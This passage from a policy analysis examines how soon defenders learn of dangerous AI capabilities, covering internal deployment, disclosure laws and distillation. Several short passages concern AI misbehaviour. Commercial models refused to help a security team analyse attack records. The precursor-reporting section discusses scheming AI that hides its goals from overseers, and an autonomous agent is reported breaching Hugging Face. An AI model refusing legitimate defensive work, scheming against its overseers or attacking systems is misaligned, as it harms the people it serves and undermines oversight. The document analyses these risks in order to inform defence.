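| GPT-5 | 3 weeks | access for an outside tester | release | Delaney and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview | 6 weeks | internal use | announcement | Delaney and colleagues |

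GPT-4 is the clearest case of a long gap between training and release. OpenAI finished its pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, around August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. This is compatible with other accounts, which put the period of internal use and safety work at about six months. The ten-month figure for o1 is less certain because it counts from a date when the project existed but may not yet have had a model with o1's abilities.

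Delaney and colleagues cite the three weeks for GPT-5 as a sign that internal periods have shortened, but they note in a footnote that the figure covers only METR's access to the model. OpenAI may have tested it for longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that their developers also seem to have used before release, but doesn't give durations.

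Outsiders can know of an AI advance before they can use or test the model themselves. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI had a model capable of gold-medal performance in the leading international mathematics competition, and that the public would have to wait months for it. The public also had to wait months for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

Releasing a model does not necessarily end the developer's lead, because the developer could keep a more dangerous version for itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, uses "internal deployment" for systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, defines it by the work the model does, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core infrastructure,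 so it includes models that customers can also use. Delaney and colleagues also include released models that staff run with greater abilities or fewer safety filters.

Two estimates put the typical lead at a little over two months. The America First Policy Institute says that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Buck guesses that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the median view among company staff he had asked was similar. His figure covers everything relevant to AI safety, and he thinks staff no longer learn about capabilities much earlier than outsiders do, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

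The lead could grow again, because a company whose models speed up its own research also helps its competitors if it sells access to them. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. Only 20% expected public release. One participant thought that companies would keep their strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained from it. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that using such models internally affects which systems the public gets later, and when. An outsider who extrapolates from past releases could therefore misjudge when the next capability will arrive.

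### How close the rivals are

Published estimates support the premise that rivals are months behind, at least behind publicly known models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, DeepSeek put its own V4 three to six months behind the leading models, while CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind. If the leading developer has an unreleased model two months ahead of the public frontier, a rival four months behind that frontier is six months behind the best existing model.

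When a rival can start catching up depends on its method. Buck thinks developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, which requires answers from a model they can query. A developer using distillation can't start until the leading company gives customers access to its model, so the leading company's training alone doesn't bring the developer's equivalent any closer. A rival working independently can start at any time, and may already have an equivalent model that nobody outside has heard of.

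Developers can misjudge what other companies know. Buck has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about how it trained models to reason step by step, while wrongly assuming that other companies already knew.

An adversary can steal a model instead of catching up with its developer. AI Frontiers points out that an adversary who wants the most advanced system has to steal it before release, because the developer may have something better by release day. In July 2025, an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's company xAI.

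### Who hears before release

Developers have reasons to say little during the internal period. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and might push them to speed up their own work. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. METR favours more openness, but it compares delayed disclosure to the responsible handling of software flaws, where whoever finds a zero-day doesn't announce it immediately. It also concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection.

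Information still gets out. Participants in the interview study expected staff to leak milestones and companies to boast about their results, and Buck says that researchers at AI companies occasionally tell him things that sound like important secrets. This may help a well-connected researcher but probably not a hospital's security manager, and a rumour would rarely be specific or credible enough to justify taking the hospital's network offline for repairs. Laws in California and New York now require large developers to report on some risks of internal use, but a report to a regulator doesn't by itself warn the hospital.

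The direct way to inform defenders sooner is to give them early access. AI Frontiers proposes using the period before public release as an adaptation buffer, when security firms would use unreleased models to find and fix flaws before attackers could use public models. Government bodies and other outside groups tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, so people outside a company can learn about an unreleased model without that knowledge becoming public.

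Suppose a developer has a model for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent arrives four to seven months after release, as AISI's estimate suggests. A security firm that learns of the capability as soon as the model exists has six to nine months before the equivalent arrives, which is the most anyone can have if they rely on evidence from a working model. A hospital that first hears of the capability on release day has four to seven months.

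## Warning defenders before release: forecasts and reporting duties

Because Toner's buffer starts at a clear forecast of a capability, a defender's date of knowledge (K) can come before the capability exists (E). If the hospital group in the invented case had acted on a forecast made two months before the capability appeared, it would have had 12 months to prepare, compared with six from general release. Its share of the lag consumed would have been −20%. When no forecast is good enough to act on, defenders depend on the developer disclosing a model to someone before releasing it, and laws now require some of these disclosures.

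### Forecasts and advance notices

In 2025, Toner judged that a clear forecast already existed for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun. She cited OpenAI's document on Deep Research, which described its models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". A year earlier, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) had written in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that tests of the most advanced models gave no immediate cause for concern. They still wanted Congress to set up a warning system, because capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

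The forecast "on the cusp" doesn't include a date or a pathogen. A government can act on it by stockpiling masks or screening orders for synthetic DNA, since those measures work against many pathogens. A vaccine developer may need to know which pathogen to prepare for. The forecast's date can therefore count as the date of knowledge for one defender but not for another.

Developers can also give notice of a particular model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. It began rolling the model out 27 days later. If an open-weight equivalent follows four to seven months after release, as AISI's estimate suggests, a vendor that acted on the notice has about five to eight months before it appears. The notice came before the release, but the model already existed by then. Vendors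 also had to decide how much to spend on a danger that OpenAI had not confirmed.

Forecasts that extend past trends can miss a sudden jump. AISI estimated how quickly models' hacking ability was doubling, but newer models exceeded that trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that its panels of experts and experienced forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Underestimates leave defenders with less time than they planned for. If an ability doubles every six months, a model twice as good as the trend predicts arrives six months early, which could be as long as the whole lag.

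Forecasters who warn on weaker evidence miss fewer capability jumps but raise more false alarms. Which error matters more depends on what it costs to act. Suppose a hospital could spend $1 million on a measure that would prevent a $10 million loss if the forecast is right. It should do so if the forecast has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the measure means closing operating theatres and costs $6 million, the hospital needs to be more than 60% sure. A forecast may therefore justify better backups months before it justifies anything drastic. Backups also help against ordinary criminals, so the money isn't wasted if the forecast is wrong.

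### Precursors: warnings from simpler skills

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest that developers report the simpler skills a model needs before it can have a dangerous capability, which they call precursory capabilities. Developers could then warn of the dangerous capability before a model has it, without guessing. The paper compares this to a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which in turn takes good hand-eye coordination. An observer who sees the thief gain each skill can therefore tell that the thief is getting closer to being able to empty the vault.

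Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with its developers' goals. The system must first be able to reason about itself, then about the people who oversee it, and then about why it might hide its goals from them. Later zones include the ability to achieve goals covertly, and to do so under strong oversight. Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute when their own tests first revealed it, before release.

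For hacking, the precursors might include recognising a flaw in a piece of code, writing a working attack and carrying out a long plan across several machines. If a skill is necessary, a model without it probably lacks the final capability too, provided the testers drew out the model's abilities well. The skill's presence is harder to interpret. The small models in Fort's tests could recognise the FreeBSD flaw, but none reproduced Mythos Preview's attack. A vendor that knew only that the models could recognise the flaw would have known that one obstacle was gone, but not how long the others would remain. An AI system might also reach the final capability without a skill that people need, in which case testing for that skill would give no warning.

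Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already break some dangerous capabilities into simpler tasks, but their lists of tasks differ. Pistillo and Stix want a common list so that an institute can compare reports from several companies.

They also found that, in 2024, companies shared such information late. None of the voluntary codes they reviewed, including the commitments the White House obtained from developers, required companies to report dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, on 8 August. If the lag were four months, a defender who waited for the card would have lost 86 days and had about five weeks left. OpenAI and Anthropic published the documents for o1-preview and Claude 3, respectively, on release day.

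### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) offers a fuller proposal for who should tell whom about "dual-use" capabilities, which could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also be useful for defence. The researchers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, and adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the process for reporting software flaws.

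The process starts with a finder, who may be a member of the developer's staff, a contracted evaluator such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher. The finder fills in a standard form and sends it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. O'Brien and colleagues want a deadline for developers' reports and cite two precedents. A 2022 American law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, and federal agencies have one hour. They also suggest that developers report what they expect from models they plan to train, which would let the coordinator collect forecasts as well as test results.

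The coordinator's staff check that each report is in the right category, so that a finding about biological weapons doesn't end up with cybersecurity specialists. They give priority to finders whose reports are likely to be good, such as developers and professional evaluators. O'Brien and colleagues would also like a common scale of urgency, modelled on the one that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software flaws, which has four possible decisions: "Track", "Track*", "Attend" and "Act". Users of the common scale would have to agree on rough magnitudes, because one person might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths and another only if it could cause a thousand.

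They expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies. An office of 15 people with an $8 million budget could handle these, at $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

Next, the coordinator passes the report to a working group for that kind of risk. A government agency leads each group, which also includes companies and civil society organisations. The Department of Energy might lead on nuclear weapons, for example, and CISA on hacking. A report of a threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President and the National Security Council. Some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, don't fit any existing agency, so the coordinator would deal with them until someone more suitable took over.

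Developers in the group can then restrict access to the model, power companies can strengthen their systems, and firms that make synthetic DNA can improve their screening. These measures work only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't yet use it, so the coordinator has to control who hears what, and when.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented case. Partway through a training run, a developer finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find flaws in several industries' systems so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country develops a similar model, but the country's attacks have little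 effect.

The good outcome in this example depends on defenders having that year. With AISI's more recent figure for the lag, they would have only four to seven months, plus whatever time the model spent inside the company. The example also assumes that every operator installs the patches.

In their shorter memo, Kraprayoon and colleagues recommended putting the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce. The bureau was already receiving developers' test results under a 2023 executive order, but passed on little of this information. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty the proposal was meant to build on.

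### What the law makes developers report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes some of these duties. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its reporting duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

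The only report that the public can read in full, apart from redactions, is due when a company deploys a new model, though the company may publish it earlier. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Letting selected firms use the model to search their own software for flaws therefore seems to count as deployment, so the report would be due at restricted release.

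For models still in internal use, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The office must keep them confidential and show them only to staff who need them. They are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a hospital can't use that law to get them.

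Three months is long compared with the time models now spend inside companies. If a six-week internal period, like Mythos Preview's, begins at a random point in a three-month cycle, there is a 54% chance that it ends before the next summary is due.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack qualifies only if the AI carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal gang extort money from hospitals may therefore never appear in a summary if the gang chooses the targets and directs the attacks.

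Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports usually come too late to serve as warnings. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, even though the theft alone could end the usable window for anyone the thieves might attack.

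The EU's AI Act has an earlier deadline. As Pistillo and Stix explain, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model having "high impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. Pistillo and Stix consider two weeks too slow, but the second trigger can come before the capability, so the notice could in principle arrive before the model can do anything dangerous. The Commission learns only that a model has crossed a general threshold, which is much less than a software vendor needs to know. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that California's reports are public, while similar disclosures under the EU law go directly to regulators.

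| Report | Deadline | Recipient | Can a hospital read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, new model | By deployment | The public | Yes, apart from redactions |
| California, internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| California, critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in the urgent cases | Only in anonymised totals |
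| EU, high-impact capabilities | Two weeks | European Commission | No, the notice goes to the regulator |

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report the anonymised totals each year, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's counterpart to SB 53 is the RAISE Act. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to warn the people whose systems its model could attack.

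### The dispute over Anthropic's February Risk Report

A company can promise more in its own policy than the law requires. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February seems to have come out the same day. An early version of Mythos Preview also went into internal use that day, and readers on LessWrong asked whether the report should have covered that model.

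The policy probably didn't require the February Risk Report to include Mythos Preview. Under the policy, a Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only when Anthropic determines that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic may not have reached that view by 24 February. It later conceded that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk when it first chose to use Mythos Preview internally. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour only after internal use had begun.

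The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges two possible breaches of Anthropic's policy. The policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of a model's risks after determining that an internal model is in scope. If Anthropic made that determination on 24 February, the discussion was due by 25 March. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on 7 April, which was in time only if Anthropic made the determination on 9 March or later, or never made it. The policy sets no deadline for the determination itself. The update called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the post says it is unclear whether that was a "significant" additional risk.

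The writer thinks the other allegation is stronger. The policy also requires a risk discussion when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report. Several large companies had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April, and the policy doesn't define "publicly deploy". One commenter replied that the phrase naturally means that members of the public can use the model, which they couldn't. Others pointed out that Anthropic cited this rule in the system card to explain why it was publishing a risk discussion in April, even though the model still wasn't available to the public.

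The commenter's reading of "publicly" seems more natural. But under that reading, a company can give a model to a dozen outside firms without triggering either the rule for public models or, if it postpones its determination, the rule for internal ones. SB 53 avoids this by defining deployment as giving a third party access to a model.

An earlier discussion might not have helped software vendors much. The policy's four categories of risk are non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, automated research, and sabotage by the AI, so Anthropic could have published a complete discussion in March without mentioning that Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws in other people's software.

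Risk Reports can still inform outsiders about a model they can't use. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the August 2026 edition discussed an unreleased "Model 2". On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The edition covered events only up to 15 July, about a month before publication. Zvi writes that that gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

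### Secrecy, leaks and reports that go no further

Companies may resist reporting because they worry that a government office with weaker security will leak their trade secrets or damage their reputation. O'Brien and colleagues would limit this risk by having the coordinator collect only the information it needs to send a report to the right group. Pistillo and Stix would tighten security as a capability approaches a red line, and classify the information if necessary. Classification would make leaks less likely, but an engineer without a security clearance at a hospital's software supplier couldn't read the warning.

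Toby Shevlane and colleagues suggested waiting until deployment to share detailed test results, so as not to spur competitors. Pistillo and Stix reply that a neutral government institute doesn't compete with the companies and can keep their results confidential.

How much a leak matters depends on how likely it is and how much it speeds up attackers. Suppose a confidential warning reaches vendors two months before release, with a 20% chance of a leak that would bring the open-weight equivalent forward by three months. Vendors gain two months from the warning and lose an average of 0.6 months to the risk of a leak, so they are 1.4 months better off on average. But if the leak happens, they are a month worse off than if the developer had told nobody until release. A vendor with almost no margin might reasonably object to that risk, and so might a hospital that never received the warning.

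The law can discourage reports too. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets could commit a crime by receiving them, and proving that a model can design an illegal drug might involve making the drug. Companies that share test results directly with each other worry about competition law. O'Brien and colleagues want legal protection for people and companies that report, and a way for whistleblowers to reach officials who understand AI. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell California's Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public.

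If the definition of a dangerous capability is vague, companies may report everything to avoid liability, and too many reports could be as unhelpful as too few. Several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues consulted worried instead that an alarm that responds only to large jumps could miss a series of small improvements that add up to a serious danger. Kraprayoon and colleagues describe their system as a "fire alarm" of this kind. They would start with it because it is cheap, and move to continuous monitoring once there was more evidence that models threatened national security.

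*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* considers only American companies, law and government agencies. Through an American reporting duty, defenders can learn about the closed model that shows what is coming, but not when a foreign developer such as Z.ai has caught up internally. Pistillo and Stix propose that safety institutes in different countries exchange reports if each can keep the information secure.

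For a small defender, the most serious objection is that a report may reach an agency and go no further. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the coordinator send each report to a whole working group at once, so that no agency has to decide alone whom to tell. A software vendor in that group might hear quickly, but its customers would still depend on the vendor to tell them.

Suppose the developer in the invented case reports the capability its staff found in month 1. If it reports every three months, the average wait until the next report is six weeks. The agency then takes two weeks to sort the report, and the vendor waits another two before telling its customers. The hospital hears in the middle of month 3, half a month before general release. If the developer had to report within 72 hours and the later delays were the same, the hospital would hear early in month 2, nearly two months before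 release. If the agency files the report and tells nobody, the hospital learns of the capability on release day, however promptly the developer reported it.

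## Public release as the start: what it tells defenders and what it gives attackers

Most defenders hear nothing about a model before its release, so release day is the earliest they could start work. Anyone can look up the release date, whereas outsiders can only estimate when a capability appeared in training. Every defender gets the news at once, including those too small to be on a developer's list of trusted partners. Published lags are also measured from release, so a defender who starts that day can use figures such as AISI's four to seven months without adjusting them.

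General release also lets defenders try the model on their own systems. Suppose the hospital group builds a copy of its network and has a new model attack it ten times. AISI estimated a cost of $85 a run for Anthropic's Opus models. At that rate, the ten attacks would cost $850, plus the wages of whoever builds the copy. If the model gets in four times through the same old appointment-booking server, the group knows to replace that server first. It could not have learned this from a benchmark, because nobody else has the same network.

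### What defenders still don't know on release day

Defenders learn from a release that a model exists, but not which harmful tasks it can do. The hospital has to decide what to test and find someone to test it. If that takes six weeks and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after release, the hospital has two and a half months to act on the results.

Safeguards make testing harder. If the model refuses to attack the copied network, the hospital learns little about what the model would do for someone who got round the refusals. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured the leading American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

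Refusals can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Commey recounts that the company's response team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial frontier models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often defenders run into such refusals.

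Restricted and general release also inform different people. When Anthropic gave selected firms access to Mythos Preview, those firms could test their software with it, while everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's description. A lag table usually gives only one date for each model, but Commey suggests recording four: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the day a given group of users can run it.

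### How a release can help attackers

The objections so far concern K, the date when defenders learn of the capability. A release can also change U, the date when attackers can use it. In that case, the release both informs defenders and gives attackers access.

Misuse of the hosted model is the quickest way for this to happen. If an attacker gets around the safeguards on release day, U and K are the same day and the usable window is zero. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits, and they published this while the model was still available only through a hosted service. Stronger safeguards can delay U, and a developer can ban an attacker it notices.

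A slower route is distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher" (Toner, 2026). If the developer publishes the student's weights, attackers can get some of the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

Rivals can also learn just from an announcement that somebody has succeeded. A company that was dividing its researchers between three approaches may put them all on the one that seems to have worked.

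How much these routes matter depends on what rivals would have done without the release. Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0 and keeps it secret until releasing it in month 2 or month 5. If rivals work independently, they will publish an open-weight equivalent in month 10 whatever the developer does. If they need the model's answers to build theirs, they will publish six months after its release, in month 8 or month 11.

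| Rivals | Release | Equivalent arrives | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Month 2 | Month 10 | 8 months |
| Independent | Month 5 | Month 10 | 5 months |
| Dependent | Month 2 | Month 8 | 6 months |
| Dependent | Month 5 | Month 11 | 6 months |

With independent rivals, three more months of secrecy cost defenders three months. With dependent rivals, secrecy moves both dates and costs them nothing.

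In practice, some rivals may work independently while others depend on the release. Let R be the release month, I the month in which the independent rivals finish, and D the number of months the dependent ones need after release. The equivalent arrives at I or R + D, whichever is earlier, so the usable window is the smaller of I − R and D. If I = 10 and D = 6, defenders have six months as long as the developer releases the model by month 4. Each month of secrecy after that shortens the window by a month.

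A single rival can also depend partly on the release. Suppose a rival would finish in month 10 on its own but works twice as fast once it has the model's answers. If the release comes in month 2, the remaining eight months of work take four, so the window is four months. If it comes in month 5, the window is two and a half months. Each month of secrecy therefore shortens the window by half a month.

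A developer can make better use of a delay by warning some defenders during it. A software vendor warned in month 2 about a model released in month 5 has nine months before dependent rivals catch up, compared with six if the developer had released the model in month 2. It has eight months before independent rivals catch up, the same as with the earlier release. The warning can describe what the model does without supplying answers that rivals could train on. Toner similarly argued to the Senate that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

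In principle, the published lags could help show which case is closer to reality. Models that their developers held back for longer should have shorter release-to-release lags if rivals are independent, and about the same lags if rivals are dependent. But making this comparison requires knowing when developers finished their models, and outsiders know that for only a few models.

### What happened when software flaws became public

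The same problem is older in computer security, where announcing a flaw informs both the people who use the software and the people who attack it. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded, looking for malicious files that exploited a flaw before it became public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Defenders who learned of these flaws from the disclosure were therefore about ten months behind the attackers on average.

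After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Most attackers therefore started after disclosure, though a few already knew of the flaws. The damage probably rose by much less than the number of attacks, since the first to find a flaw tend to save it for valuable targets, and later attackers mostly catch people who haven't installed the patch.

A flaw that stays secret can remain useful for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. Within a year, outsiders had found only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The data came from a private source and may not be typical, but it suggests that attackers who don't already know of a flaw depend heavily on disclosure.

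AI capabilities seem to spread much faster. With lags of four to seven months, a developer that doesn't disclose a capability can expect to keep it secret for months at most. But those figures can't show whether other developers would have taken longer without the release.

Delay can also make defenders slower. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled the best time to publish a flaw. A public body sets a protected period, after which it will publish the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. They found that vendors typically patch later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period to hurry them. Commey sees the same structure in a policy of giving an AI model to selected defenders before everyone else, except that the danger is an adversary obtaining a substitute model instead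 of rediscovering the flaw. If a vendor takes three months to patch when the protected period is three months, and five when it is six, the longer period adds only one month between the patch and publication.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that the same can't be assumed for AI research. The balance depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether defenders can use it, and whether there is a fix they can easily distribute.

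Defenders can't patch a general capability the way they patch a software flaw. If a vendor fixes 50 flaws that a new model finds in its product, customers who install the update are protected from those flaws. But attackers can still use the model to search other products, and its successor may find more flaws in this one. Attackers who use a model to write persuasive fraudulent emails don't need a software flaw. To protect against them, a bank has to change how it confirms payments and retrain its staff, which takes much longer than installing an update.

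The comparison is too pessimistic about AI in one respect. A notice about a software flaw helps defenders fix that flaw, while a released model can help them find other flaws. How much this helps depends on whether defenders can use the model before attackers do.

### The evidence on distillation

The most detailed public account of rivals using a release is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says all three mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks.

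Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Some of the answers could be used directly as training data. In other cases, the companies had Claude generate tens of thousands of tasks for training their own models.

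The MiniMax case gives the best evidence about timing, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. If the account is right, MiniMax began using the new Claude model to train its own within a day of the release. The case doesn't show how much sooner MiniMax reached any particular capability as a result.

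Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data that matched particular employees and, in some cases, reports from other firms. But it competes with these companies and supports American restrictions on selling them chips. In the same statement it argues that people wrongly take the companies' rapid progress as proof that the restrictions have failed. In a later letter to senators, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, it alleges that a fourth company, Alibaba, conducted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026.

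In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI went further. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and asserts that it significantly shortens their timelines. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but not for the original R1.

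Other sources suggest that rivals depend only partly on distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation helps China remain an "even faster follower", which implies that Chinese companies would follow without it. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the student model's ability depends partly on how many answers its developer obtains and how much computing power the developer has. A delayed release would therefore delay only some of a rival's work.

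Developers are also trying to make distillation slower. OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a model's private reasoning is especially valuable to copy because it contains steps that the final answer omits. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks recovered this reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time, and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time after OpenAI updated the safeguards. Rivals can still collect the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and records of how the model uses tools.

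Distillers can also turn to another developer. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that, according to Anthropic's early evidence, the company's new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had then relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September and the accusation came in October, so if the sources are right, the two companies used Astra's answers to build new models in under two months. Nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm the accusation.

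Some countermeasures against distillation could also mislead defenders. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A security firm that sends thousands of similar requests to find out what a model can do might look like a distiller, receive altered answers, and underestimate the model.

### Did Kimi K3 depend on Claude?

In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of developing it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between routes of access to avoid detection. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence,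 and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

Fable probably didn't play a large part in Kimi K3's training, because Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before customers could use Kimi K3. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claims that Moonshot was already evaluating Kimi K3 internally in April or May. Even if that's true, Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in the last stage of training, when developers refine a model that already has most of its knowledge. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

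Kimi K3's behaviour also suggests that it may have been trained on Claude's output. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on LessWrong, notes that users have seen the model introduce itself as Claude. But telling Kimi K3 that it was Claude didn't change its style or behaviour, so the post infers that any Claude material had merged into Kimi's usual character. A model could also learn the name from Claude conversations that people have posted online, so this doesn't establish that Moonshot collected such conversations itself.

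Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but doesn't come close to explaining all of it. One of his reasons is that, by an unofficial estimate, Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index is on the trend for Chinese models, so there is no sudden jump to attribute to Fable. This is evidence against a large effect from Fable in particular, but weaker evidence against one from distillation in general, since the earlier models that set the trend may have benefited from it too.

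The Decoder draws a different inference from Kimi K3's test results, which were much weaker in hacking than in general ability. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so if a model were trained on Claude's answers, its training data would contain few examples of such help. The model might then match Claude elsewhere but lag in hacking. This could explain the results, but so could the company having less expertise or interest in hacking. OpenAI warns that a model trained on another model's harmless answers about coding and defence may learn skills that help with attacks, so blocking harmful requests may not keep hacking ability from spreading.

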